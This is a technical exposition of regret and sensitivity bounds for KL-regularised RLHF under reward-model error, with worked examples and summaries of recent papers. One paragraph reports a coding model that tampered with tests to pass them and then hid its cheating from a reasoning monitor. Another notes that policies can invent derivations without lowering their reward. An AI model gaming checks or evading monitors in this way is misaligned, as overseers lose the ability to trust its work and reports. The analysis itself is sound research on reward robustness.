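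Curvature also gives a shorter proof of the Lipschitz bound. Under its own reward, each Gibbs policy beats the other by at least $\frac{\beta}{2}\|\hat\pi - \pi^*\|_1^2$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute differences. Adding the two inequalities gives

$$\beta\,\|\hat\pi - \pi^*\|_1^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \Delta(y)\,\big(\hat\pi(y) - \pi^*(y)\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|\hat\pi - \pi^*\|_1.$$

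Dividing by $\beta\|\hat\pi - \pi^*\|_1$ and halving gives $\varepsilon/(2\beta)$ again.

These bounds compare exact optima, which training rarely reaches. Shen and colleagues prove that a nearly optimal policy lies close to the optimal one, but the distance shrinks only with the square root of the shortfall in the objective. For the KL penalty, a policy whose objective is $s$ below the best achievable can differ from $\hat\pi$ by up to $\sqrt{s/(2\beta)}$ in total variation. At $\beta = 0.1$, a shortfall of 0.001 allows a difference of 0.07, more than the reward error of 0.01 could cause.

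A larger $\beta$ reduces both effects, but it also makes $\pi^*$ more likely to give the worse response. With the true gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$ used earlier, this happens 12% of the time. Xu describes the same trade-off for entropy and warns that a smoother policy may give more probability to subtly wrong answers that score nearly as well as the right one.

### A jump in behaviour need not lose much reward

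In the example, the greedy policy goes from an even split to always choosing A, but it loses no true reward because A and B are equally good. More generally, let $y^*$ be the best response and $\hat y$ the one that $\hat r$ ranks highest. Then

$$r^*(y^*) - r^*(\hat y) = \underbrace{r^*(y^*) - \hat r(y^*)}_{\le\,\varepsilon} + \underbrace{\hat r(y^*) - \hat r(\hat y)}_{\le\,0} + \underbrace{\hat r(\hat y) - r^*(\hat y)}_{\le\,\varepsilon} \;\le\; 2\varepsilon.$$

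The new response is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse, however different it is. In a sequence of choices, the total loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a KL penalty, a small error causes even less regularised regret, of order $\varepsilon^2/\beta$.

A jump can still matter, because $r^*$ scores one response at a time, while people also care about properties of the whole policy, such as variety and consistency between model versions. If ten openings for a story are equally good, a greedy policy gives every user the same one, and its expected reward is no lower than if it varied them. Retraining the reward model could shift its scores by 0.01 and change the assistant's tone for everybody, which would be a problem for a company that had built a product around the old tone.

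The guarantee also covers only what $r^*$ measures. If $r^*$ measures only whether final answers are correct, a policy can replace sound derivations with invented ones without lowering its score under $r^*$. Xu cites results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct reasoning. Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of responses that met all of the user's constraints fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. Xu attributes the decline to a reward that left out those constraints. If $r^*$ includes them, the reward error is large, so the $2\varepsilon$ bound permits a large loss.

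Xu also interprets some published failures as jumps, which is less convincing. In one OpenAI experiment, a coding model learned to pass tests by tampering with them. Researchers then penalised it whenever a monitor detected cheating in its written reasoning. The model solved more tasks honestly, but when it cheated, the monitor almost never caught it. Xu acknowledges that the size of the reward change is unknown. The penalty probably changed the reward a lot for the responses it affected, and a large change in reward can transform a policy without any discontinuity.

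### A clear winner protects the greedy policy

Ties are the extreme case of a small gap between the best and second-best responses. If the best response's true reward is at least $g$ higher than any other's, and the estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on every response, then its estimated reward is at least $g - 2\varepsilon$ higher than any other's. The greedy choice therefore stays the same whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $g/2$. With a gap of 0.3, for example, any error below 0.15 leaves it unchanged.

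Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, uses this fact to study how fast a reward model learns which response is best. A greedy method optimises the current $\hat r$ with a KL penalty and adds nothing to encourage exploration or caution. Kang measures *temperature-zero regret*, the true reward lost by picking the response that $\hat r$ ranks highest. When the comparisons come from $\pi_{\rm ref}$, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, $n$. Earlier bounds on regularised regret fall only as $1/n$. In online training, the total loss over all rounds stays below a fixed constant however long training continues, whereas the earlier bound on cumulative regularised regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

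The proof has three steps. First, rewards within half a gap of each other have the same best response, so the candidate rewards fall into finitely many groups, each with its own best responses. Second, a candidate from the wrong group must then predict people's choices worse than the true reward does, by at least some fixed margin in average log-loss. Third, the probability that such a candidate fits $n$ random comparisons at least as well as the true reward shrinks exponentially with $n$.

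Exponential decay can still be slow. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the margin is 0.01, the bound given by Kang's formula falls by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, for every 9.3 million comparisons. The proof shows that a positive margin exists but gives no way to calculate it for a real reward model.

A more serious limitation is that the gap condition must hold for every reward the model could learn, not just the true one. Suppose the model's weights can vary continuously, and one setting ranks A first while another ranks B first. Moving gradually between the two settings must produce a tie at some point, which violates the condition. A continuous family can therefore satisfy the condition only if all its members already agree on the best response, in which case there is nothing to learn. The theorems are informative for a finite list of candidate rewards or a family that splits into separate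 pieces, but not for ordinary neural networks.

Kang's simulation suggests that the conclusion may hold beyond the cases the theorem covers. The simulation has six possible responses and a reward with 25 weights, and Kang selected a problem in which the true gap is at least 0.27 for all 20,000 prompts. Kang notes that the family of rewards breaks the theorem's condition, because setting all the weights to zero makes every response tie. In online training, the loss still fell to almost zero within 100 comparisons. With a fixed dataset, an exponential curve fitted the decline better than a $1/n$ curve, explaining 88% of the variance in the logarithm of the loss compared with 66%.

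A gap in the true reward alone may explain this. Under Zhu and colleagues' bound for linear rewards, the probability that the error exceeds a fixed size falls exponentially with $n$ if the comparisons test every direction. Once the error is less than half that gap, the top response is correct, whatever other rewards the family contains.

Language probably doesn't have such gaps, since moving a comma in the best response usually produces another that is just as good. Kang suggests applying the condition to responses that differ meaningfully and cites research on people's inability to distinguish very similar options, but that inability is a reason to expect ties. Considering only responses that $\pi_{\rm ref}$ can produce doesn't help much either, because a standard language model gives every string of tokens some probability unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely tokens. The condition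 is more plausible when a reward model picks from a short list, such as eight candidate answers to a mathematics problem.

The trained policy can be far from $\pi^*$ even when $\hat r$ gives the best response the highest reward. The two reward models that estimated a true gap of 1 as 0.5 and 1.5 both have zero regret at temperature zero, but training on either one does not produce $\pi^*$.

### An experiment with a slightly altered reward model

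Xu looked for this sensitivity by training versions of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a large model that handles images and text. The training prompts concerned safety, human values or general tasks, and each category had its own reward model. Two versions used the same mix of prompts, but Xu slightly modified the safety reward model for one of them. The two versions' scores differed substantially on a range of safety and human-values benchmarks unlike the training data. Xu considers this strong evidence that small reward changes can shift the policy.

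The evidence is weaker than that because the theorems measure a reward change by its largest effect on any prompt and response, and Xu does not report the size of the alteration in those terms. A small edit to a reward model can change some scores a great deal. Xu also does not report repeat runs, which would show how much two models differ when only the random seed changes. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu names training noise as a source of such variation.

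A third version strengthens this concern. It used the original reward models, but Xu removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe. Its performance also changed markedly. Xu's explanation assumes that the model averages the three rewards with weights that depend on the prompt, and that removing the data affected how it learned those weights. The theorems, however, treat the weights as fixed. Since the reward models stayed the same, something other than reward error must have changed the policy, and it could also explain some of the difference between the first two versions.

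The policy would have been sensitive to reward error in any case, because the KL coefficient was 0.001. If the Gibbs bound applied, guaranteeing a total variation of at most 0.1 would require a reward error below 0.0002. The policy's behaviour could therefore change a lot even if the map from rewards to policies were continuous.

Xu also sampled eight responses per prompt and used group normalisation, which usually means subtracting the group's average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four responses score 0.01 above the average and four score 0.01 below it, normalisation turns these differences into +1 and −1. A small reward error can therefore become a large training signal when responses nearly tie, before the KL penalty has any effect.

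One could test the theorem directly by shrinking the alteration to the reward in stages, measuring the largest change it makes to the rewards of a fixed set of responses, and repeating each training run with several random seeds. If the map from reward to policy is Lipschitz, the difference between the policies should shrink at least in proportion to the alteration, down to the level of random variation. If the map is discontinuous at that reward, the difference would remain large however small the alteration became.

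## How much performance does a uniformly small error cost?

If $\hat r$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $r^*$ on every prompt and response, the regularised regret is at most $2\varepsilon$ and also at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$. The second bound is much smaller when $\varepsilon$ is well below $\beta$. Both limit how much the policy loses, whereas the Lipschitz bound on total variation limits only how far it moves. Neither regret bound covers the loss in true reward alone, which can be many times larger.

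### The linear bound

The value $J_r(\pi)$ is an expected reward minus a penalty that does not depend on the reward. Changing every reward by at most $\varepsilon$ therefore changes the value of any policy by at most $\varepsilon$. Shift $\hat r$ by the best constant for each prompt, which leaves $\hat\pi$ as it was. Then

$$J_{r^*}(\pi^*) \;\le\; J_{\hat r}(\pi^*) + \varepsilon \;\le\; J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi) + \varepsilon \;\le\; J_{r^*}(\hat\pi) + 2\varepsilon.$$

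The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ maximises $J_{\hat r}$. Hamidieh and colleagues prove this bound for their combined policies.

The proof holds for any penalty, and for a network that cannot represent every policy, as long as $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ are the best policies that the network can represent. If training stops early, when $J_{\hat r}$ is still $s$ below its maximum, the bound becomes $2\varepsilon + s$.

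### The quadratic bound

A sharper bound follows from the identity behind the Gibbs policy, which makes the regret equal to $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)$, averaged over prompts. Fix a prompt and let $\Delta = \hat r - r^*$, again with the best constant removed. Both policies are Gibbs policies with the same $\pi_{\rm ref}$, so multiplying $\hat\pi$ by $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$ and normalising gives $\pi^*$. Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

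$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[e^{-\Delta/\beta}\big] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Delta].$$

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, says that this expression is at most $w^2/(8\beta^2)$ if $\Delta$ lies in an interval of width $w$. Here $w = 2\varepsilon$, so the divergence is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta^2)$ and

$$J_{r^*}(\pi^*) - J_{r^*}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

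We can prove the lemma by replacing $1/\beta$ with a variable $u$ that grows from zero. At $u = 0$, the expression and its first derivative are both zero. Its second derivative is the variance of $\Delta$ under a reweighted version of $\hat\pi$, which, as before, cannot exceed $\varepsilon^2$. Integrating twice shows that the expression is at most $u^2\varepsilon^2/2$.

The two bounds are equal at $\varepsilon = 4\beta$. The table gives both bounds at $\beta = 0.1$, along with the largest regret that any combination of true reward, error and reference policy can produce. This maximum occurs when every error is either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, and it equals $\beta(k - 1 - \log k)$, where $k = c/(1-e^{-c})$ and $c = 2\varepsilon/\beta$.

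| Uniform error $\varepsilon$ | Linear bound | Quadratic bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.0123 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.67 |

The quadratic bound is almost exact for errors up to about half of $\beta$. The linear bound becomes tighter only when the error exceeds $4\beta$, and an error of $4\beta$ can already change the odds between two responses by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000. In the worst case for $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\hat\pi$ gives 90% probability to a response that has only 0.04% probability under $\pi^*$.

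The quadratic bound is also more sensitive to incomplete training. If the policy's value under $\hat r$ is $s$ below the maximum, combining the identity with the earlier bound of $\sqrt{s/(2\beta)}$ on the distance from $\hat\pi$ gives a regret of at most

$$\left(\sqrt{s} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\beta}}\right)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a shortfall of only 0.001 raises the bound from 0.0125 to 0.021. The linear bound rises from 0.1 to 0.101.

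### Why small errors cost so little

The regularised objective is flat at its maximum, so moving the policy a small distance from $\pi^*$ lowers the objective in proportion to the square of that distance. A reward error of $\varepsilon$ moves the policy by roughly $\varepsilon/\beta$, and the curvature of the objective is proportional to $\beta$. The objective therefore falls by an amount of order $\beta(\varepsilon/\beta)^2 = \varepsilon^2/\beta$.

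Zhao and colleagues derived a similar quadratic bound in 2024 by differentiating the regret with respect to the reward error. The regret is at most $1/\beta$ times the mean of $\Delta^2$ under the Gibbs policy for some reward between $r^*$ and $\hat r$. For a uniform error, their bound is twice the one from Hoeffding's lemma, but it has the advantage of depending on a mean squared error, the quantity theorists can bound when the reward comes from a finite sample.

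### The loss in true reward is not quadratic

The objective is flat at $\pi^*$ only because two slopes cancel. A small move that raises the expected reward also raises the KL penalty by the same amount, to first order. Leaving out the penalty removes the cancellation:

$$\text{raw-reward loss} = \text{regularised regret} + \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\rm ref}) - \mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})\big].$$

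The term in brackets is generally proportional to $\varepsilon$. Differentiating the expected true reward along the path from $r^*$ to $\hat r$ shows that, for small errors, the raw-reward loss is about

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(r^*, \Delta).$$

If $\hat r$ tends to underrate the better responses, the covariance is negative and the policy loses true reward, whereas the policy gains true reward if $\hat r$ tends to overrate them.

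We return to the prompt with two equally likely responses, a true reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, and assume that $\hat r$ understates the gap by $2\varepsilon$.

| Uniform error $\varepsilon$ | Raw-reward loss | Regularised regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.0051 |
| 0.01 | 0.0043 | 0.000043 |
| 0.001 | 0.00042 | 0.00000042 |

Each tenfold reduction in the error divides the regret by about 100 but the raw-reward loss by only about 10.

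The loss in true reward can be much larger than the regularised regret, even when the quadratic bound is small. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the better of two responses is rare under $\pi_{\rm ref}$, with odds of 1 to 22,000. A true reward gap of 1 multiplies those odds by about 22,000, so $\pi^*$ gives each response half the time. If $\hat r$ has an error of 0.05 on each response, reducing the gap to 0.9, then $\hat\pi$ gives the better response only 27% of the time. The regularised regret is 0.011, within the quadratic bound of 0.0125, but the loss in true reward is 0.23, more than twice the linear bound of 0.1. The objective falls much less than the true reward because $\hat\pi$ stays closer to $\pi_{\rm ref}$, which makes its penalty about 0.22 smaller.

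The value of that saving depends on why the developer uses the penalty. A developer who wants to keep the model's writing fluent may value closeness to $\pi_{\rm ref}$ for its own sake, but one who uses the penalty only as a precaution against reward error has lost 0.23 and gained nothing that users would notice. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) study models trained on users' corrections to the models' drafts. They observe that developers often want to match the regularised optimum but care only about the unregularised cost, which in this setting is the amount of editing.

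Their lemma for this case says that the excess cost is at most twice the largest possible cost times the total variation between the two policies. The same reasoning works for rewards, without the factor of two. If true rewards span a range $R$, the raw-reward loss is at most $R$ times the total variation, and hence at most

$$\frac{R\,\varepsilon}{2\beta}.$$

In the example with the rare response, this gives 0.25, close to the actual loss of 0.23. A bound proportional to $\varepsilon$ is therefore the best available in general.

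Gains and losses may partly cancel over many prompts if $\hat r$ understates gaps about as often as it overstates them. A systematic error, such as always scoring unusual answers too low, would not cancel.

Nor does choosing $\beta$ to suit the error restore the quadratic rate. Let $q$ be the probability that $\pi_{\rm ref}$ gives the best response. A policy that always gave that response would pay a penalty of $\beta\log(1/q)$, and $\pi^*$ has at least as high a value as that policy. Combining this with the quadratic bound shows that the expected true reward of $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best response's reward by at most

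$$\beta\log\frac1q + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

Increasing $\beta$ makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The best compromise is $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{2\log(1/q)}$, which gives $\varepsilon\sqrt{2\log(1/q)}$. For $q = 1/1000$ this is $3.7\varepsilon$, worse than the $2\varepsilon$ that a greedy policy guarantees.

### How many comparisons a target regret requires

The squared reward error typically falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. With a linear bound, the regret therefore falls as $1/\sqrt n$, and reaching a target regret $\tau$ takes a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\tau^2$. With a quadratic bound, the regret falls as $1/(\beta n)$, and the required number of comparisons is proportional to $1/(\beta\tau)$. Halving the target regret under the quadratic bound takes twice as many comparisons, instead of the four times as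 many needed under the linear bound.

Earlier analyses of RLHF had included the KL penalty but bounded the regret by the size of the reward error, and so arrived at $1/\tau^2$. Zhao and colleagues used their quadratic relation to prove the faster rate for small $\tau$. They also proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case than a number of comparisons of order

$$\min\left(\frac{\log N}{\beta\tau},\ \frac{\log N}{\tau^2}\right),$$

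where $N$ measures how many meaningfully different rewards the model could learn. The faster rate takes over once $\tau$ is below $\beta$, up to a constant. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.001$, the first term is a hundredth of the second.

Their hard case for the lower bound has many prompts with two responses each. On every prompt, one response is better by a small amount $c$, and knowing which is better on some prompts reveals nothing about the others. Identifying the better response takes about $1/c^2$ comparisons per prompt. When $c$ is small compared with $\beta$, a learner that hasn't identified it has regret of about $c^2/\beta$, because the objective is flat near its maximum. The hardest gap for a target regret of $\tau$ is therefore about $\sqrt{\beta\tau}$, which requires about $1/(\beta\tau)$ comparisons per prompt. When $c$ is large compared with $\beta$, the regret is about $c$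 instead, so the learner needs about $1/\tau^2$ comparisons per prompt.

The algorithm behind the upper bound collects data in two stages. In the first, people compare pairs of responses from $\pi_{\rm ref}$, and developers fit a reward and train an intermediate policy on it. In the second, people compare responses from the intermediate policy, and developers refit the reward to all the data. The first stage is meant to bring the uniform error below $\beta$. After that, no policy on the path from $\pi^*$ to $\hat\pi$ gives any response more than $e^4$ (about 55) times as often as the intermediate policy does, so a small average error on the intermediate policy's responses is enough to bound the regret.

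In a simulation with five possible responses, dividing the data equally between the two stages gave much lower regret than drawing all of it from $\pi_{\rm ref}$.

The first stage can need more comparisons than the second, however. It takes about $D^2/\beta^2$, where $D^2$ is the largest ratio between the squared error on a single response and the mean squared error under $\pi_{\rm ref}$. The second takes about $1/(\beta\tau)$. Both counts are multiplied by the same factor, which includes a term exponential in the reward range. For a linear reward with 4,000 features, $D^2$ is about 4,000 even with an ideal reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$ the first stage then takes 400,000 comparisons, before the common factor, whatever the target. The second stage takes more only if $\tau$ is below 0.000025. For any realistic target, the number of comparisons in the guarantee therefore comes mainly from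 making the error uniformly small, and the faster rate in $\tau$ hardly reduces it.

#### Learning while the policy is in use

A similar change of rate occurs in online learning, where regret is summed over $T$ rounds. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, analysed a simple version with $K$ options, no prompts and direct but noisy observations of the reward. When $\beta$ is above $\sqrt{K/T}$, their algorithm's total regret grows as $K(\log T)^2/\beta$. Below that threshold, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{KT}$, as it would without a penalty. They prove nearly matching lower bounds in both cases. With ten options, the slower growth begins after about 1,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.1$, but only after about 10 million at $\beta = 0.001$.

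The improvement again applies only to the regularised objective. Ji and colleagues point out that learning still takes on the order of $1/\tau^2$ samples when performance is measured by reward alone, and that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may not be the best one for ordinary regret. Kang avoids this limit and gets exponentially fast rates for reward alone by assuming a clear gap between the best response and the rest.

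Ji and colleagues' algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of options it has rarely tried. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, show that total regret can grow at a polylogarithmic rate without a bonus if each response is sampled from the Gibbs policy for the current estimate (greedy sampling). The penalty keeps some probability on every response that $\pi_{\rm ref}$ can give, so the algorithm keeps collecting information about all of them. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, one Gibbs policy can give a response up to $e^{2/\beta}$ times as often as another. Their bound for direct reward observations includes this factor, which is 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ and about 485 million at $\beta = 0.1$. They therefore find that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, while an exploration bonus has the better guarantee when it is weak.

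### When no reward in the class is exactly right

All these sample-complexity results assume that the model can represent $r^*$, so that the error goes to zero with enough data. If it cannot, some error remains however many labels developers collect.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, measure this limitation by $\zeta$, the smallest uniform error that any reward in the class achieves. If someone handed the developer that best reward, the quadratic bound would limit the regret to $\zeta^2/(2\beta)$. But a learner has to find a good reward from noisy data, and the one that fits the data best need not have the smallest uniform error. They prove that an online algorithm can nevertheless keep its total regret over $T$ rounds to order

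$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[d\,\log(NT/\delta) + T\zeta^2\Big],$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $N$ is the number of candidate rewards and $d$ is the eluder dimension, which measures how often a new response can still be informative after the learner has seen many others. For linear rewards it is roughly the number of features.

Dividing by $T$ gives the average regret per round, in which the first term shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows and the second stays at $\zeta^2/\beta$. The unavoidable error therefore adds regret of the same order as the quadratic bound for the best reward in the class, and having to learn from data does not make this regret linear in $\zeta$. With $\zeta = 0.05$, the second term dominates after about $400\,d\log(NT/\delta)$ rounds. After that, a more flexible reward model would improve the guarantee more than further labels.

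The algorithm fits a reward by least squares and adds a bonus to every response, equal to a term for statistical uncertainty plus $\zeta$. With high probability, the resulting estimate is at least $r^*$ everywhere and exceeds it by at most twice the bonus. When the estimate is never too low, the learner's policy has the largest mean squared reward error of any policy on the path from $\pi^*$ to it. Since the data come from the learner's policy, the learner can control this error, and therefore the error along the whole path.

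The result does not yet carry over to ordinary RLHF, because the learner observes noisy rewards directly and Hong and colleagues leave preference data to future work. The algorithm also takes $\zeta$ as an input, and setting it would require knowing how far $r^*$ lies from every reward in the class. They suggest running several copies with different guesses and using an existing method to choose among them. For tasks with $H$ successive decisions, the term in $\zeta^2$ carries a factor of $H^3$, which is a million for a 100-token response if each token counts as a decision.

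Their guarantee is also for regularised regret, so it does not rule out a persistent first-order loss in true reward. In the example with the rare response, suppose the reward class cannot represent a gap above 0.9. The best reward in the class then has a uniform error of 0.05, and a policy trained on it loses 0.23 in true reward however much data developers collect.

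## What if the error is small only on average?

The bounds in $\varepsilon$ hold only if the reward error is limited for every possible response, which no test can establish. Developers test a reward model on a sample of responses, so they learn its average error on similar responses. If the model makes no serious mistakes on 10,000 sampled responses, it could still make them on up to about 3 in 10,000 responses, at 95% confidence.

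A small average error on the sample guarantees little about the trained policy unless the sample also covers the responses that this policy writes. Training multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and then normalises. If $\hat r$ mistakenly scores 0.03% of responses 1 point above all the others, then at $\beta = 0.1$ training raises their share to 87%.

### Carrying the error over from the data to the policy

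Tang and colleagues make this precise with a *change of measure*, which rewrites an average over the policy's responses as a weighted average over the data. Take any fixed policy $\pi$ and compare its value under $\hat r$ with its value under $r^*$. The KL penalty is the same in both, so it cancels and leaves the average reward error on the policy's own responses. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of the labelled prompts and responses, and let $w = \pi/\rho$ be the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the data's. Then

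$$J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J_{r^*}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r - r^*] = \mathbb{E}_\rho\big[w\,(\hat r - r^*)\big],$$

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J_{r^*}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\rho[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}.$$

The last factor is the root mean squared error on the data. The $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence of $\pi$ from $\rho$ is the mean of $(w-1)^2$ under $\rho$. Since $w$ averages 1, the factor in front equals $\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\|\rho)}$, which Tang and colleagues call the coverage coefficient, $C(\pi)$. It is 1 when the policy matches the data and infinite when the policy can give a response that never appears in the data.

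Both prompts and responses can shift, and $C(\pi)$ is at most the product of one factor for each. If medical questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts but 10% of the prompts users send, the prompt factor is only 1.35. The response factor can be much larger. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the labelled responses come from $\pi_{\rm ref}$, the response factor for a Gibbs policy can reach $\cosh(1/(2\beta))$, which is 1.1 at $\beta = 1$ but 74 at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a root mean squared error of 0.01 therefore allows the estimated value to be wrong by up to 0.74.

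A bound on regret follows by applying the inequality to both $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$, as in the proof of the linear bound:

$$J_{r^*}(\pi^*) - J_{r^*}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big(C(\pi^*) + C(\hat\pi)\big)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}.$$

### A rare error that training makes common

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a simple case in which this amplification is severe. Suppose $\pi_{\rm ref}$ gives a bad response with probability 0.001. Bad responses have a true reward of −1, but $\hat r$ scores them +1. All other responses have a true reward of 0, which $\hat r$ scores correctly. The mean squared error is $0.001 \times 2^2 = 0.004$.

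| $\beta$ | Bad responses from the trained policy | Coverage coefficient | Bound on the value gap | Actual value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 1.00 | 0.063 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.73% | 1.02 | 0.065 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 4.2 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 30 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

At $\beta = 0.1$ the policy gives a bad response about 96% of the time, while $\pi^*$ would do so about once in 22 million responses. The loss in true reward is 0.96 and the regularised regret is 1.60. The change-of-measure bound is almost exact here because the responses with reward error are the same ones whose probability increases.

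A larger test set would not have alarmed the developer. With a million labels, they would have measured the mean squared error of 0.004 very precisely and found that $\hat r$ was exactly right on 99.9% of responses. The outcome depends on whether the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ outweighs the rarity of the bad responses, which it does when $\beta$ is below about 0.145.

### Could a better training method avoid the loss?

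In this example, the best policy barely differs from $\pi_{\rm ref}$, so $C(\pi^*)$ is almost 1. Only the policy that training produces has poor coverage, and a cautious method could avoid that policy.

Caution stops helping when the best policy itself has poor coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study methods that can sample from $\pi_{\rm ref}$ and query $\hat r$, and that aim for high true reward without a penalty. For any such method and any coverage level $C^2 \ge 16$ that some policy attains, they prove that there is a true reward, an estimate with the stated mean squared error, and a comparison policy with coverage coefficient at most $C$ such that the method loses at least

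$$\frac{1}{4}\,C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}$$

relative to the comparison policy. Apart from the constant, the product of coverage and root mean squared error therefore cannot be improved in general.

Suppose the root mean squared error is 0.01, and $\hat r$ underrates a group of responses that makes up 1% of the data. Those responses could be 0.1 better than $\hat r$ indicates. A policy that gave only those responses would have a coverage coefficient of 10 and gain 0.1. But if $\hat r$ gives many other groups the same score, no method can identify the underrated group. Huang and colleagues give a method that penalises the $\chi^2$ divergence and matches their lower bound up to constants.

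### Measuring a policy's value from a finite sample

During training, developers estimate the policy's value from a limited number of responses. They also estimate the KL penalty, by averaging the log-ratio $\ell = \log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$ over sampled responses. A few extreme ratios can destabilise training, so a common precaution is to clip $\ell$ to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$. Tang and colleagues account for both approximations. With $n$ prompts, $K$ responses per prompt and rewards between 0 and 1, the measured value of a fixed policy differs from $J_{r^*}(\pi)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by at most

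$$\underbrace{(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{C(\pi)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\rho[(\hat r-r^*)^2]}}_{\text{reward shift}} + \underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(|\ell|-\tau)_+\big]}_{\text{clipping}}.$$

The subscript plus sign means negative values count as zero, so the clipping term is $\beta$ times the average amount cut off. The sampling term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities strays from its mean. Clipping the log-ratios makes them bounded, as the inequality requires.

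With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each, $\beta = 0.1$, $\tau = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the sampling term is 0.21. If the root mean squared error is 0.05 and the coverage coefficient is 10, the reward-shift term is 0.5. Ten times as many prompts would reduce the sampling term to 0.07 but leave the reward-shift term unchanged. Only a more accurate reward model, or labels on responses closer to those the policy generates, would reduce the reward-shift term.

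The calculation assumes that the developer fixed the policy before drawing the prompts. Tang and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound to extend it to policies chosen with the same data. The bound's sampling term grows as the choice depends more on the data. For example, picking the best of 100 saved versions of the model raises the term from 0.21 to 0.31.

The formula also gives a rule for choosing $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ increases the sampling term and reduces the clipping term, and their sum is smallest when the share of responses clipped equals twice the sum of the two square roots. This share is 14% with 1,000 prompts and 4% with 10,000. Tang and colleagues call the rule a heuristic when developers set $\tau$ from the same sample. The rule also gives the threshold at which developers can measure a given policy most accurately, which may not be the threshold that trains the best policy.

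### A regret bound with a squared error

The change-of-measure bound is linear in the root mean squared error. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a quadratic bound, which extends the $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$ bound to average errors. Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the penalty weight, so their formulas are rewritten here with $\beta$ as the weight itself.

The proof follows the same steps as for a uniform error. With $\Delta = \hat r - r^*$, let $\pi_t$ again be the Gibbs policy for $r^* + t\Delta$, on the path from the true reward to the estimate. The earlier proof replaced the variance of $\Delta$ under these policies with its upper limit, $\varepsilon^2$. Keeping the variance instead shows that, for each prompt, the regret equals exactly

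$$\frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^1 t\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(\Delta)\,dt.$$

The variance under $\pi_t$ is at most the largest ratio $\pi_t(y)/\rho(y)$ times the variance under $\rho$. Since $t$ integrates to one half,

$$J_{r^*}(\pi^*) - J_{r^*}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\Big(\sup_{t,\,y}\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\rho(y)}\Big)\,\mathrm{Var}_\rho(\hat r - r^*).$$

Dandapanthula and colleagues call the supremum the coverage factor. It is stricter than the coefficient $C$ because it takes the largest ratio instead of an average and must hold for every policy on the path. Using the variance also removes any constant error.

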